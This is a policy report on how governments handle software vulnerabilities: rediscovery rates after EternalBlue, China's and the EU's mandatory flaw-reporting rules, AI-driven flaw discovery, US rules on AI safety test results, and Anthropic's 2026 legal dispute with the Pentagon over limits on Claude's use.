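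They corrected the paper that October. Google's automated testing system had generated many of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome data, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The corrected rate was 12.7 percent overall, with 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL. People still quote the 20 percent figure, which was the top of the range before the correction.

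A simple formula turns a yearly rate into a longer-term risk. If *r* is the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year, the chance that nobody does is 1 − *r*. The chance that nobody finds it for *t* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the chance that someone does is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

At RAND's rate over five years, this is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 percent. At 20 percent a year it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

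| Yearly rate | Source | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 49% | 74% |
| 20% | Top of their first range | 67% | 89% |

If an agency holds ten flaws, each with a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered within a year, there is about a 44 percent chance that someone else finds at least one of them in that year.

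The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the rate never changes. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and searchers find those first. If half of a stock had a 40 percent yearly risk of being found and the other half had none, the average risk would be 20 percent in the first year. Only 46 percent of the flaws would be found within five years, compared with the 67 percent that the formula gives. The Harvard data are consistent with this, since more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in both Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report.

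RAND's own results suggest that 5.7 percent is too low for long periods. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long each attack lasted before its flaw became public, and half lasted no more than 5.07 years. That share is about twice what the formula predicts from their yearly rate. The average lifetime of 6.9 years corresponds to a risk of about 13.5 percent a year, close to the corrected Harvard figure.

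Much of the gap probably comes from which attacks each figure covers. The yearly figure covers the wider stock, including attacks whose status was uncertain and ones that stopped working when the maker rewrote the code. The survival estimate covers only 127 attacks with a known starting date, whose flaws were either still secret or had become public. Quoting only the 5.7 percent leaves out the study's less reassuring result.

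Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. If a spy agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret, neither dataset would include that discovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, whereas critics mainly worry about how often a rival agency finds one in secret. The Harvard team could count a second report only until the maker released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. The records for that period were also unreliable. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

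Some errors have the opposite effect. Researchers who follow each other's work may look in the same places, so their discoveries are not always independent. Flaws reported to a browser maker may also differ from those an intelligence agency keeps. In the corrected version, Herr and colleagues removed a calculation that had applied their rates to the NSA's stock, because no public research had shown what government-held flaws are like. They noted that one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak had already come to light elsewhere. That is also 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to establish a rate.

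The disagreement between the studies matters less now than it seemed to in 2017. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 13 percent, a flaw has roughly even odds of staying secret for five years, about as long as EternalBlue did.

### Why AI should raise the rate

Both studies predate AI systems that can search code on their own, but both teams gave reasons why such systems might increase rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart thought that searchers who use the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about automated testing programs, since attackers can also run widely available tools. Many people now use the same few AI models, which cost much less than a team of specialists. These models can also check old and tedious code that people have neglected, where some flaws may have lasted only because nobody was looking for them.

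By 2026, the search for software flaws had grown much larger. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an AI system on 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 confirmed flaws in two months. Almost every model the team tested could find real flaws, including models that anyone can download. Google's security company Mandiant said its system had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used free software, was publishing over 170 percent more flaws than before, according to the security firm VulnCheck.

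Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. In tests by the security company Forescout, 55 percent of models failed at basic flaw-finding in 2025. In 2026 every model succeeded, and half could produce a working attack without help. Forescout's AI tools also found a flaw that its own analysts had missed when they examined the same program by hand.

None of these results measures *r* directly. Unit 42 reported that 99.4 percent of the flaws it found were new, which could mean that software contains so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. RAND's researchers thought this was one possible reason for their low rate. But makers usually fix reported flaws, so any search of current code will turn up mostly new ones. A better test would be to give the same code to several teams using different models and count the flaws they have in common. The separate discovery of encryption weaknesses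 by Anthropic and OpenAI is at least a warning that AI companies can make similar findings at about the same time.

In the first half of 2026, attackers were no more or less likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). But if attackers exploit the same share of flaws as the total grows, there will be more attacks. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret also needs to know how soon someone else will find it. If the chance of that is 5.7 percent a year, the flaw has an even chance of staying secret for almost 12 years. At 20 percent that falls to about three years, and at 50 percent to one, so the VEP's yearly review would often come too late.

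### The case for keeping flaws

Even critics of the NSA accept that it needs some software flaws. Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that a modern intelligence agency has to keep access to some of them to reach its targets' devices. CyberScoop reported that Herr concluded from the figures on how often others rediscover the same flaws that the government should keep fewer, or examine each one more aggressively.

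Former officials' accounts suggest that EternalBlue was valuable for intelligence, but outsiders cannot check how valuable it was or whether the NSA could have learned the same things another way. The people who judged its value also had an interest in keeping it, while its loss harmed others, including hospitals and shipping companies.

Defenders also argue that few rivals can find the flaws the NSA finds, an idea its officials call "nobody but us". They may have been right in this case, since there is no public evidence that anyone else independently found the flaw behind EternalBlue while the agency was using it. The NSA lost its advantage anyway because someone took the tool. An estimate based only on rediscovery leaves out the risk of theft. If a flaw has a 5.7 percent yearly chance of rediscovery and, purely for illustration, a 5 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing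 the secret over five years is about 42 percent, compared with 25 percent from rediscovery alone. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar points to a third way to lose the secret, which is capture during an operation.

Ablon and Bogart gave a different reason to keep flaws secret. If software contains a great many flaws, fixing one protects people only slightly, because an attacker can use another. This makes sense for an ordinary flaw in an ordinary program, but not for EternalBlue, which could spread by itself through one of the world's most widely used operating systems and which the NSA's own staff considered exceptional. WannaCry's makers could use what the NSA had made, so they did not need to find a replacement or have the skill to build one.

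The NSA had several years in which it could have reported the flaw before a thief had a finished attack. The best argument for keeping it secret is that a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can go after everyone who has not installed it. But by the time the NSA told Microsoft, it no longer controlled when the tool would become public. An agency that keeps a dangerous flaw can prepare for losing control of it by drafting a public warning and setting a date after which it will tell the maker whatever happens. Neither step would have reduced the intelligence the NSA collected in the early years. Ablon and Bogart left open whether a government that knowingly keeps a flaw should bear some liability when attackers use it against a company or critical infrastructure.

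## China's rule and the EU's rule on reporting software flaws to the state

Spy agencies usually have to discover, buy or capture the software flaws they use. In September 2021, China created another possible source when it began requiring software makers to report flaws to the state, often before a fix exists. The European Union introduced a narrower duty in September 2026, covering only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. After five years, the Chinese rule offers the best evidence of what a government does with flaws that companies must hand over, although most of that evidence is indirect.

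### What the Chinese regulation requires

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), police ministry and internet regulator issued the regulation in July 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarizes it for the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Under Article 7, a company that learns of a flaw in its own hardware or software must verify it, arrange a fix and, within two days, report it to an MIIT platform. The report must include the product's name, model and version and the flaw's technical characteristics. If a company refuses to correct a breach, or the breach does serious harm, officials can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) and also fine the manager responsible.

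It is less clear who else must report. Duan and Xie wrote that organizations running networks must repair flaws in their own systems, but listed no duty to report them. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies the two-day deadline to those organizations too. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, thought the duty also covered flaws in products a company merely uses. An early penalty supports the wider reading. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free logging software used by a vast number of programs. The company told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, and MIIT then suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw to the ministry.

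The text does not order independent researchers to report what they find, but Article 9 limits what they can do with it. They may not:

- publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they agree this with the maker and the two ministries approve;
- publish tools made for exploiting flaws;
- deliberately exaggerate how dangerous a flaw is;
- publish flaws during major national events without permission from the police ministry;
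- give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

Researchers normally wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, but the ban on telling foreigners is unusual. A researcher in Shanghai may tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but may not warn a foreign security company or a foreign government whose computers are exposed. Once told, a maker that does business in China has two days to report the flaw to the state.

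### How a report could reach state hackers

MIIT, which is not a spy agency, does not publish the reports but must pass them to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team runs its own flaw database and shares the data with outside organizations, which are supposed to build it into security products. Cary and Del Rosso found that the list of these organizations included an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the US insurer Anthem; and a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attacks as well as defense.

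The MSS also receives flaws more directly. Its 13th Bureau, which handles much of its technical work, runs another national flaw database under a neutral-sounding public name, and the 2021 regulation lists that database among the places where people can report flaws voluntarily. Security companies that join it as partners must meet a quota. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, including five critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all 151 partner companies and got 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The MSS does not reveal how many flaws it actually receives.

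The regulation and the published lists therefore show a route from a company to an MSS office. No outsider has shown that the office gets the full technical report on a flaw that is still unfixed, or that hackers have used one. Cary and Del Rosso inferred this, arguing that organizations with such access would be negligent not to use it. They could not check who reads the reports inside MIIT's system, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can enter it. A US congressional commission had already gone further than this evidence allows, stating as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022) that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government.

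The strongest support for the inference predates the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analyzed how quickly the MSS database published flaws and concluded that the ministry was probably delaying serious ones while its hackers used them. The next year the company reported that the ministry had altered some of the records, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. These findings show what the MSS was willing to do with a database it controlled, but not what happens to reports sent to MIIT.

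Another clue is a sharp drop in published flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. The emergency team published a few hundred of these flaws in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, and ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspected that MIIT was not passing reports to manufacturers, because a flaw should appear in the database once the manufacturer has fixed it. One foreign company told them that it was reporting its own flaws to MIIT, receiving nothing back about flaws that others had found in its products, and hearing much less from researchers in China. A more innocent explanation is also possible, since the Atlantic Council had suggested in 2022 that the new legal climate might discourage researchers from looking for flaws at all.

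The system could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read all the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, which American companies often cannot do. Cary and Del Rosso thought this would be a significant advantage but could not confirm that the companies have such access. They still advised the United States against copying the system, partly because a shared store of reports would attract foreign spies.

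### Microsoft's evidence and its limits

Microsoft has made the best-known claim that the rule supplies Chinese hackers. In its 2022 Digital Defense Report, it wrote that groups based in China were using more zero-days. It said the increase "likely reflects" the rule's first full year, SecurityWeek reported. It was more cautious about how this happened, writing only that the rule "might enable" parts of the government to stockpile flaws.

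Microsoft offered five zero-days as possible examples: two in Zoho's ManageEngine and one each in SolarWinds Serv-U, Atlassian Confluence and Microsoft's own Exchange. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, commented that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory. Compulsory reports also cannot explain two of the examples, because the rule took effect on September 1, 2021. SolarWinds had fixed the Serv-U flaw in July, and attackers were already exploiting one of the Zoho flaws in August.

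Microsoft also wrote that the government must receive a report before the product's owner does. In Duan and Xie's summary, however, the maker files the compulsory report, so it already knows about the flaw. The danger comes from the time between that report and the day customers install a fix.

Even a clear rise in zero-day attacks could have had other causes. China stopped its researchers from traveling to foreign hacking contests in 2017. A 2018 regulation then required contestants at home to report the flaws they found to the government first, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Either step could have given state hackers more flaws to use without the 2021 rule. The researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare that China probably also has more people working on attack techniques than its rivals. Better detection would also raise the count, which includes only the attacks that somebody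 noticed.

Later figures don't show a steady climb. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days exploited worldwide in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Those totals include exploitation by criminals and by every country's spies. Google attributed at least ten of the 2025 cases to groups linked to China, which it ranked as the heaviest users of zero-days for traditional espionage. TechInformed reported that, according to Google, this had been true for nearly a decade, so the pattern began well before China's rule.

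Better proof would be a case in which a company reported a flaw to MIIT and a Chinese group then exploited it before it was public. The closest known case involves a different channel, a Microsoft program that gives security companies early notice of fixes. In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether Chinese hackers had learned from the program about the SharePoint flaws they used against the National Nuclear Security Administration and others. It did not publicly establish a leak, but it stopped giving sample attack code to participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

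### The EU's reporting duty

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU law on the security of products that connect to a device or a network. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duty began on September 11, 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it, but it need not report other flaws, however serious. It must also report severe security incidents that affect its products.

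The manufacturer reports an exploited flaw in stages:

- within 24 hours, an early warning that the flaw exists, naming the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is on sale;
- within 72 hours, general information about the product, the flaw and the attack, any remedies, and how sensitive the manufacturer considers the information;
- within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, a final report on the flaw's severity, the remedy and anything known about the attacker.

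The fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than the Chinese maximum.

Manufacturers submit these reports through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to one country's computer security response team, usually where the manufacturer has its main base. That team passes it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is sold. It may also share some information with the regulators that check products, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A report about a popular program could therefore reach all 27 national teams within days.

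The team that receives a report can withhold it from the other teams in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer asks. It needs a justified cybersecurity reason and may wait only as long as is strictly necessary. It must tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to pass the report on. In rarer cases, for example when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA receives only an outline in the meantime. A separate European Commission act covers withholding reports.

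Preparations ran late. ENISA's platform was still not live on June 29, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). On August 19 manufacturers had instructions but no final web address for their reports, according to SIQ's *Reminder* (2026). Ireland's response team now links to the platform and lets manufacturers open an account when they file their first report. It also gives an email address for use only when ENISA declares the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Little public information is available so far about how many reports have arrived, how often teams have withheld them or whether the early warnings have prevented any attacks.

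### The 2023 open letter

The Commission's original 2022 draft of the EU law required manufacturers to send ENISA the details of an exploited flaw within 24 hours, even if no fix existed. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts, some of them from Google, Arm and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published an open letter asking the negotiators to reconsider.

The signatories mainly argued that dozens of government agencies would gain access to an up-to-date list of software that nobody could yet protect. The agencies could do little with the list, since the manufacturer normally has to write the fix, but anyone who stole it could use it to choose targets. The signatories also feared that governments would use the flaws for spying or surveillance, because the draft did not forbid it and most EU countries had no transparent oversight of such use. They expected researchers to become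 less willing to report flaws to manufacturers if their reports could end up with the state.

The signatories preferred that the EU drop the duty. Failing that, they wanted it to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. They also wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only after a fix was public, and within 72 hours of that point. Manufacturers would have no duty to report flaws that researchers had exploited in good faith. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers for flaws, had raised a similar objection to China's rule in 2021. She told The Record that if the United States and its partners copied the rule, they would create "an unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for adversaries to steal.

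The EU answered the letter mostly through the law that negotiators agreed on in November 2023. In its preamble, they defended early reporting as a way to give ENISA and the national teams the overview they need to protect people across the EU. As the letter had requested, they exempted flaws found through good-faith research from the reporting duty. They also reduced the 24-hour report to a brief warning, moved the details to the 72-hour report and allowed the national teams to hold reports back. The EU's governments had already proposed sending reports to national teams instead of only to ENISA that July, so that change wasn't a response to the letter.

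The negotiators rejected the two most important requests. Manufacturers still have to report flaws before a fix exists, and the law does not explicitly ban agencies from using the reports for spying.

The limit to exploited flaws makes the EU's store much smaller than the letter might suggest. A rough estimate of its size is the number of flaws arriving each year multiplied by the average time each stays unfixed. Cary and Del Rosso cited an average of nine days between report and fix in 2018–2019. At that average, if all 90 zero-days in the 2025 count had gone through the EU's platform, it would have held only about two unfixed ones at a time (90 × 9 ÷ 365). At an average of 60 days, it would have held about 15. On the same nine-day assumption, the yearly minimum of 1,955 flaws for the MSS database comes to about 48 at a time.

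The few flaws on the EU's list would still be valuable to a thief. Each has already worked against someone and could be used on many more victims, as WannaCry's makers did with EternalBlue. But each is also already known to at least one attacker, so withholding it from its manufacturer and the authorities would not keep it secret. China's rule also covers flaws that attackers may not know about, and a leak of those would create a new danger.

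### Who sees the reports and who could stop their misuse

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any flaw a maker learns of in its product | Only flaws that attackers have exploited |
| Who receives the reports | MIIT, then the police ministry and the national emergency team | One national team and ENISA, then teams in other countries where the product is on sale |
| Can a spy agency see them? | An MSS office is on the list of organizations that get the emergency team's data | It depends on the country |
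| Limits on use by the state | None that outsiders can enforce | A general duty of confidentiality, with no explicit ban on spying |

Not every EU country keeps its response team separate from its security services. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Hungary's national cybersecurity center was part of the Special Service for National Security, which carries out secret surveillance for other Hungarian agencies. The Act does not forbid this. A careful government can keep the reports away from its spies, but manufacturers must send them even if they do not trust the governments that will receive them.

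An explicit ban would have given auditors and employees inside the agencies a clear rule to enforce, but enforcing it from outside would have been hard. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each country, so ENISA and the Commission have no general power to inspect a spy agency. A national court or parliament might have that power, but somebody would first have to notice the misuse. A manufacturer whose customers are under attack can seldom tell whether an agency learned of the flaw from its report or found it independently. In China, the duties and fines that Duan and Xie summarized apply to companies and individuals, and no independent court or regulator could hold the MSS to a promise.

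An EU manufacturer that finishes a fix within 72 hours has little to fear from the detailed report, and one that needs longer can ask the national team to hold the report back. Duan and Xie listed no similar way to postpone a report to MIIT.

### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Both rules apply however a manufacturer learned of a flaw, so AI matters mainly because it can increase the number of flaws manufacturers find. Unit 42's AI search of open-source software found about seven times as many flaws in two months as the MSS's partner companies must submit in a year. A Chinese company that ran a similar search on its own products would have two days to report each result. Under the EU's rule, the same company would have to report a flaw only after an attacker used it. If Chinese officials received too many reports to sort by hand, they could use AI to sort them. China has backed contests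 in finding, exploiting and fixing flaws automatically since 2017, and *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes these contests as useful for both attack and defense.

AI developers often find flaws in other companies' software. The EU does not require them to report these flaws, because its reporting duty applies to the product's manufacturer. It is less clear whether a Chinese developer must report them, since Alibaba Cloud's penalty suggests that officials may expect a report anyway. China's ban on sending details abroad would also keep the developer from comparing its discoveries with a foreign laboratory's to judge how likely others are to find the same flaws.

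Brief reports are riskier now than when the EU designed its early warning. Knowing only that a particular product contains an exploitable flaw used to be of limited help to a thief without expert skills, but such a thief can now use an AI model to search the product for the flaw.

Neither rule suits every kind of sensitive AI finding, and neither covers a test result showing that a model helps people make a pathogen. The EU's duty to report starts only when there is evidence of an attack, and an eavesdropper using a weakness in encryption may leave no evidence. The Chinese rule lets a researcher tell a product's foreign maker about a flaw, but an encryption method can have many users abroad and no single maker to tell.

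The NSA's proposed first look at AI findings is more like China's rule than the EU's, because the proposal and China's rule both concern weaknesses that attackers may not yet know about. Harm could start from a government's own copy of such a finding if the government lost it or used it.

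## How US priorities for AI findings changed between 2023 and 2026

For about a year, the United States also legally required developers of the largest AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Biden created the requirement in an order he signed in October 2023. It took effect around the end of January 2024, and President Trump ended it in January 2025, though agencies could keep the results they already had. Since then, the office that tests AI models has a new name and mission, and defense and intelligence officials have taken charge of a new reporting system, so a company that shared test results in 2024 now depends on officials it may never have dealt with.

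### The duty to report

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring regular reports from companies that were building, or planned to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. A company had to report:

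- its training plans and how it protected the training process from attackers;
- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests and what it had done to reduce the dangers it found.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ computing operations, one-thousandth of the general threshold.

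Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry to meet defense needs and collect information from companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that Biden stretched the law too far, because earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises rather than to regulate a technology. No court settled the question before Biden's order was repealed.

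In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report information, including safety test results. That September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to tell the bureau every quarter whether they were training a model above a computing threshold or planned to within six months, and to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

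Use limits restrict information to the purpose for which someone gave it, and Biden set them on some related work. The Energy Department had to build its tests for nuclear, biological and other threats "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The Department of Homeland Security had a similar limit when it consulted AI companies and other experts about such weapons. But Biden set no use limit on the developers' own reports, and he gave national defense as one reason for collecting them, so a military agency that used a report to plan an attack would not clearly have broken the order.

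A year later, Biden issued a White House memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to the director of the NSA and other officials. It covered AI safety and ways to use AI for national security. Military interest in AI models therefore predated Trump's return to office.

### Voluntary testing and the repeal

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both that year. Neither the institute nor the companies published the agreements.

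On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order and dozens of others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Three days after the repeal, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to cancel or change anything that conflicted with his policy. Neither of his orders told agencies what to do with the test results they already held.

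The repeal ended the duty to report, but the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and stayed in place. Testing therefore continued while the institute waited for direction from the new administration.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation would replace the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Lutnick complained that officials had imposed "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. But he also promised to keep commercial AI systems secure.

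Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. CAISI stayed within NIST. Its work with companies would include research on both securing and "harnessing" commercial AI, according to NIST (2025).

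Observers disagreed about how much US priorities had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift away from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the decision on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing the core mission as unchanged under a new name.

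MacKenzie was largely right about the tests. Biological weapons and software flaws had also been prominent in Biden's order, so a company sharing a model with CAISI could expect many of the same tests. Carvao's point applies more to how officials use the results. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Such a comparison can warn users about a risky product and also help American companies sell theirs.

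### What happened to the results already handed over

The Commerce Department has not published which companies reported under Biden's order, what they reported or which other agencies saw the reports. There is also no public account of whether the review Trump ordered in January 2025 covered them. The reports probably still exist, because federal agencies may not destroy official records without approval from the National Archives.

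| Material | Who received it | Known promises | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports under Biden's order | Commerce Department | Confidentiality | A statute, though the president can lift it |
| Results from the 2024 agreements | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Terms not public | General law against revealing trade secrets; anything more is unknown |
| Results of the Energy and Homeland Security work | Those departments | Use only to guard against the threats | An executive order, revoked in 2025 |

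The Defense Production Act gave companies the strongest promise of confidentiality. Officials may not disclose information that companies supply under it in confidence, and anyone who deliberately does so can face a fine or up to a year in prison. But the president can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy would harm national defense. The act also restricts only disclosure, so officials could still use a report for a purpose the company had not expected.

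A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority. It applies under any president and also protects material that companies gave voluntarily. But it was written mainly to stop leaks, and would do little to stop agencies from lawfully sharing test results with each other.

The use limits on the Energy and Homeland Security departments would have been more helpful to companies worried about military use. They were also the easiest to remove, since a president could end them at any time. Companies could not have enforced them in court even while the order was in effect.

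### New people inside the agencies

New people can gain access to an agency's files without any change to its mission. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice. He told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Within weeks, DOGE staff had access to sensitive files at several agencies, and the people described in those files mostly learned about it from the news.

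One of the agencies was OPM, whose personnel files hackers had stolen a decade earlier. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Office of Personnel Management*, Judge Denise Cote found in June 2025 that OPM had probably broken a privacy law, and had departed from its own security practices, when it let DOGE staff into its records. She issued a preliminary injunction restricting their access.

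Other courts were more willing to give DOGE access to government records. That same month, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August 2025, a federal appeals court threw out a different judge's order that had barred DOGE from files at OPM, the Treasury and the Education Department.

The Social Security case later showed that a court may know little about such access. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected some of its earlier statements to the judge. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside company's server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there.

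These lawsuits concerned personal records and relied largely on the Privacy Act, which protects individuals, so an AI company could not use that law to protect its test results. Agencies generally have to warn a company before they release its confidential material to the public, but no similar general rule requires a warning when other people in the government start reading it.

DOGE's access also created a possible conflict of interest. Musk controlled xAI, a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models the AI Safety Institute had been testing under agreements signed in August 2024, before DOGE existed. There is no public evidence that DOGE staff opened the test results. Trump's instruction to agency heads to make records available did not cover classified files, but it did cover unclassified results on the Commerce Department's computers.

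### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic sued the Defense Department while continuing to brief other parts of the government on what its newest model could do. The dispute was about limits on the use of a product, Claude, rather than a finding, but it is the best available evidence of what can happen when a company insists on use limits that the government rejects.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for them. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even to carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

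In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

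On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might compel it under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to obtain developers' test results. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

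The ban may have affected safety work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which has worked with AI developers on tests of nuclear risks, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear from the court's account whether the pause or the orders covered any of those tests.

#### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected to what he described as Anthropic's wish to approve operational decisions, and to its increasingly "hostile" manner in the press. An Anthropic executive had increased Michael's distrust by questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic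 submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on broader grounds. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. On this view, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do with AI, and a company's terms of service should not add restrictions beyond those in law.

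Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before using it. It also offered to help the department switch suppliers. The company claimed that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

#### The rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Lin noted that, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here." She also thought it inconsistent to call a company a saboteur while threatening to declare its product essential.

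The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic to Anthropic and in April declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent some authorized uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

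The rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the other, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

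Lin considered Anthropic's lack of a remote switch strong evidence that the company could not sabotage an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions. She warned that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat.

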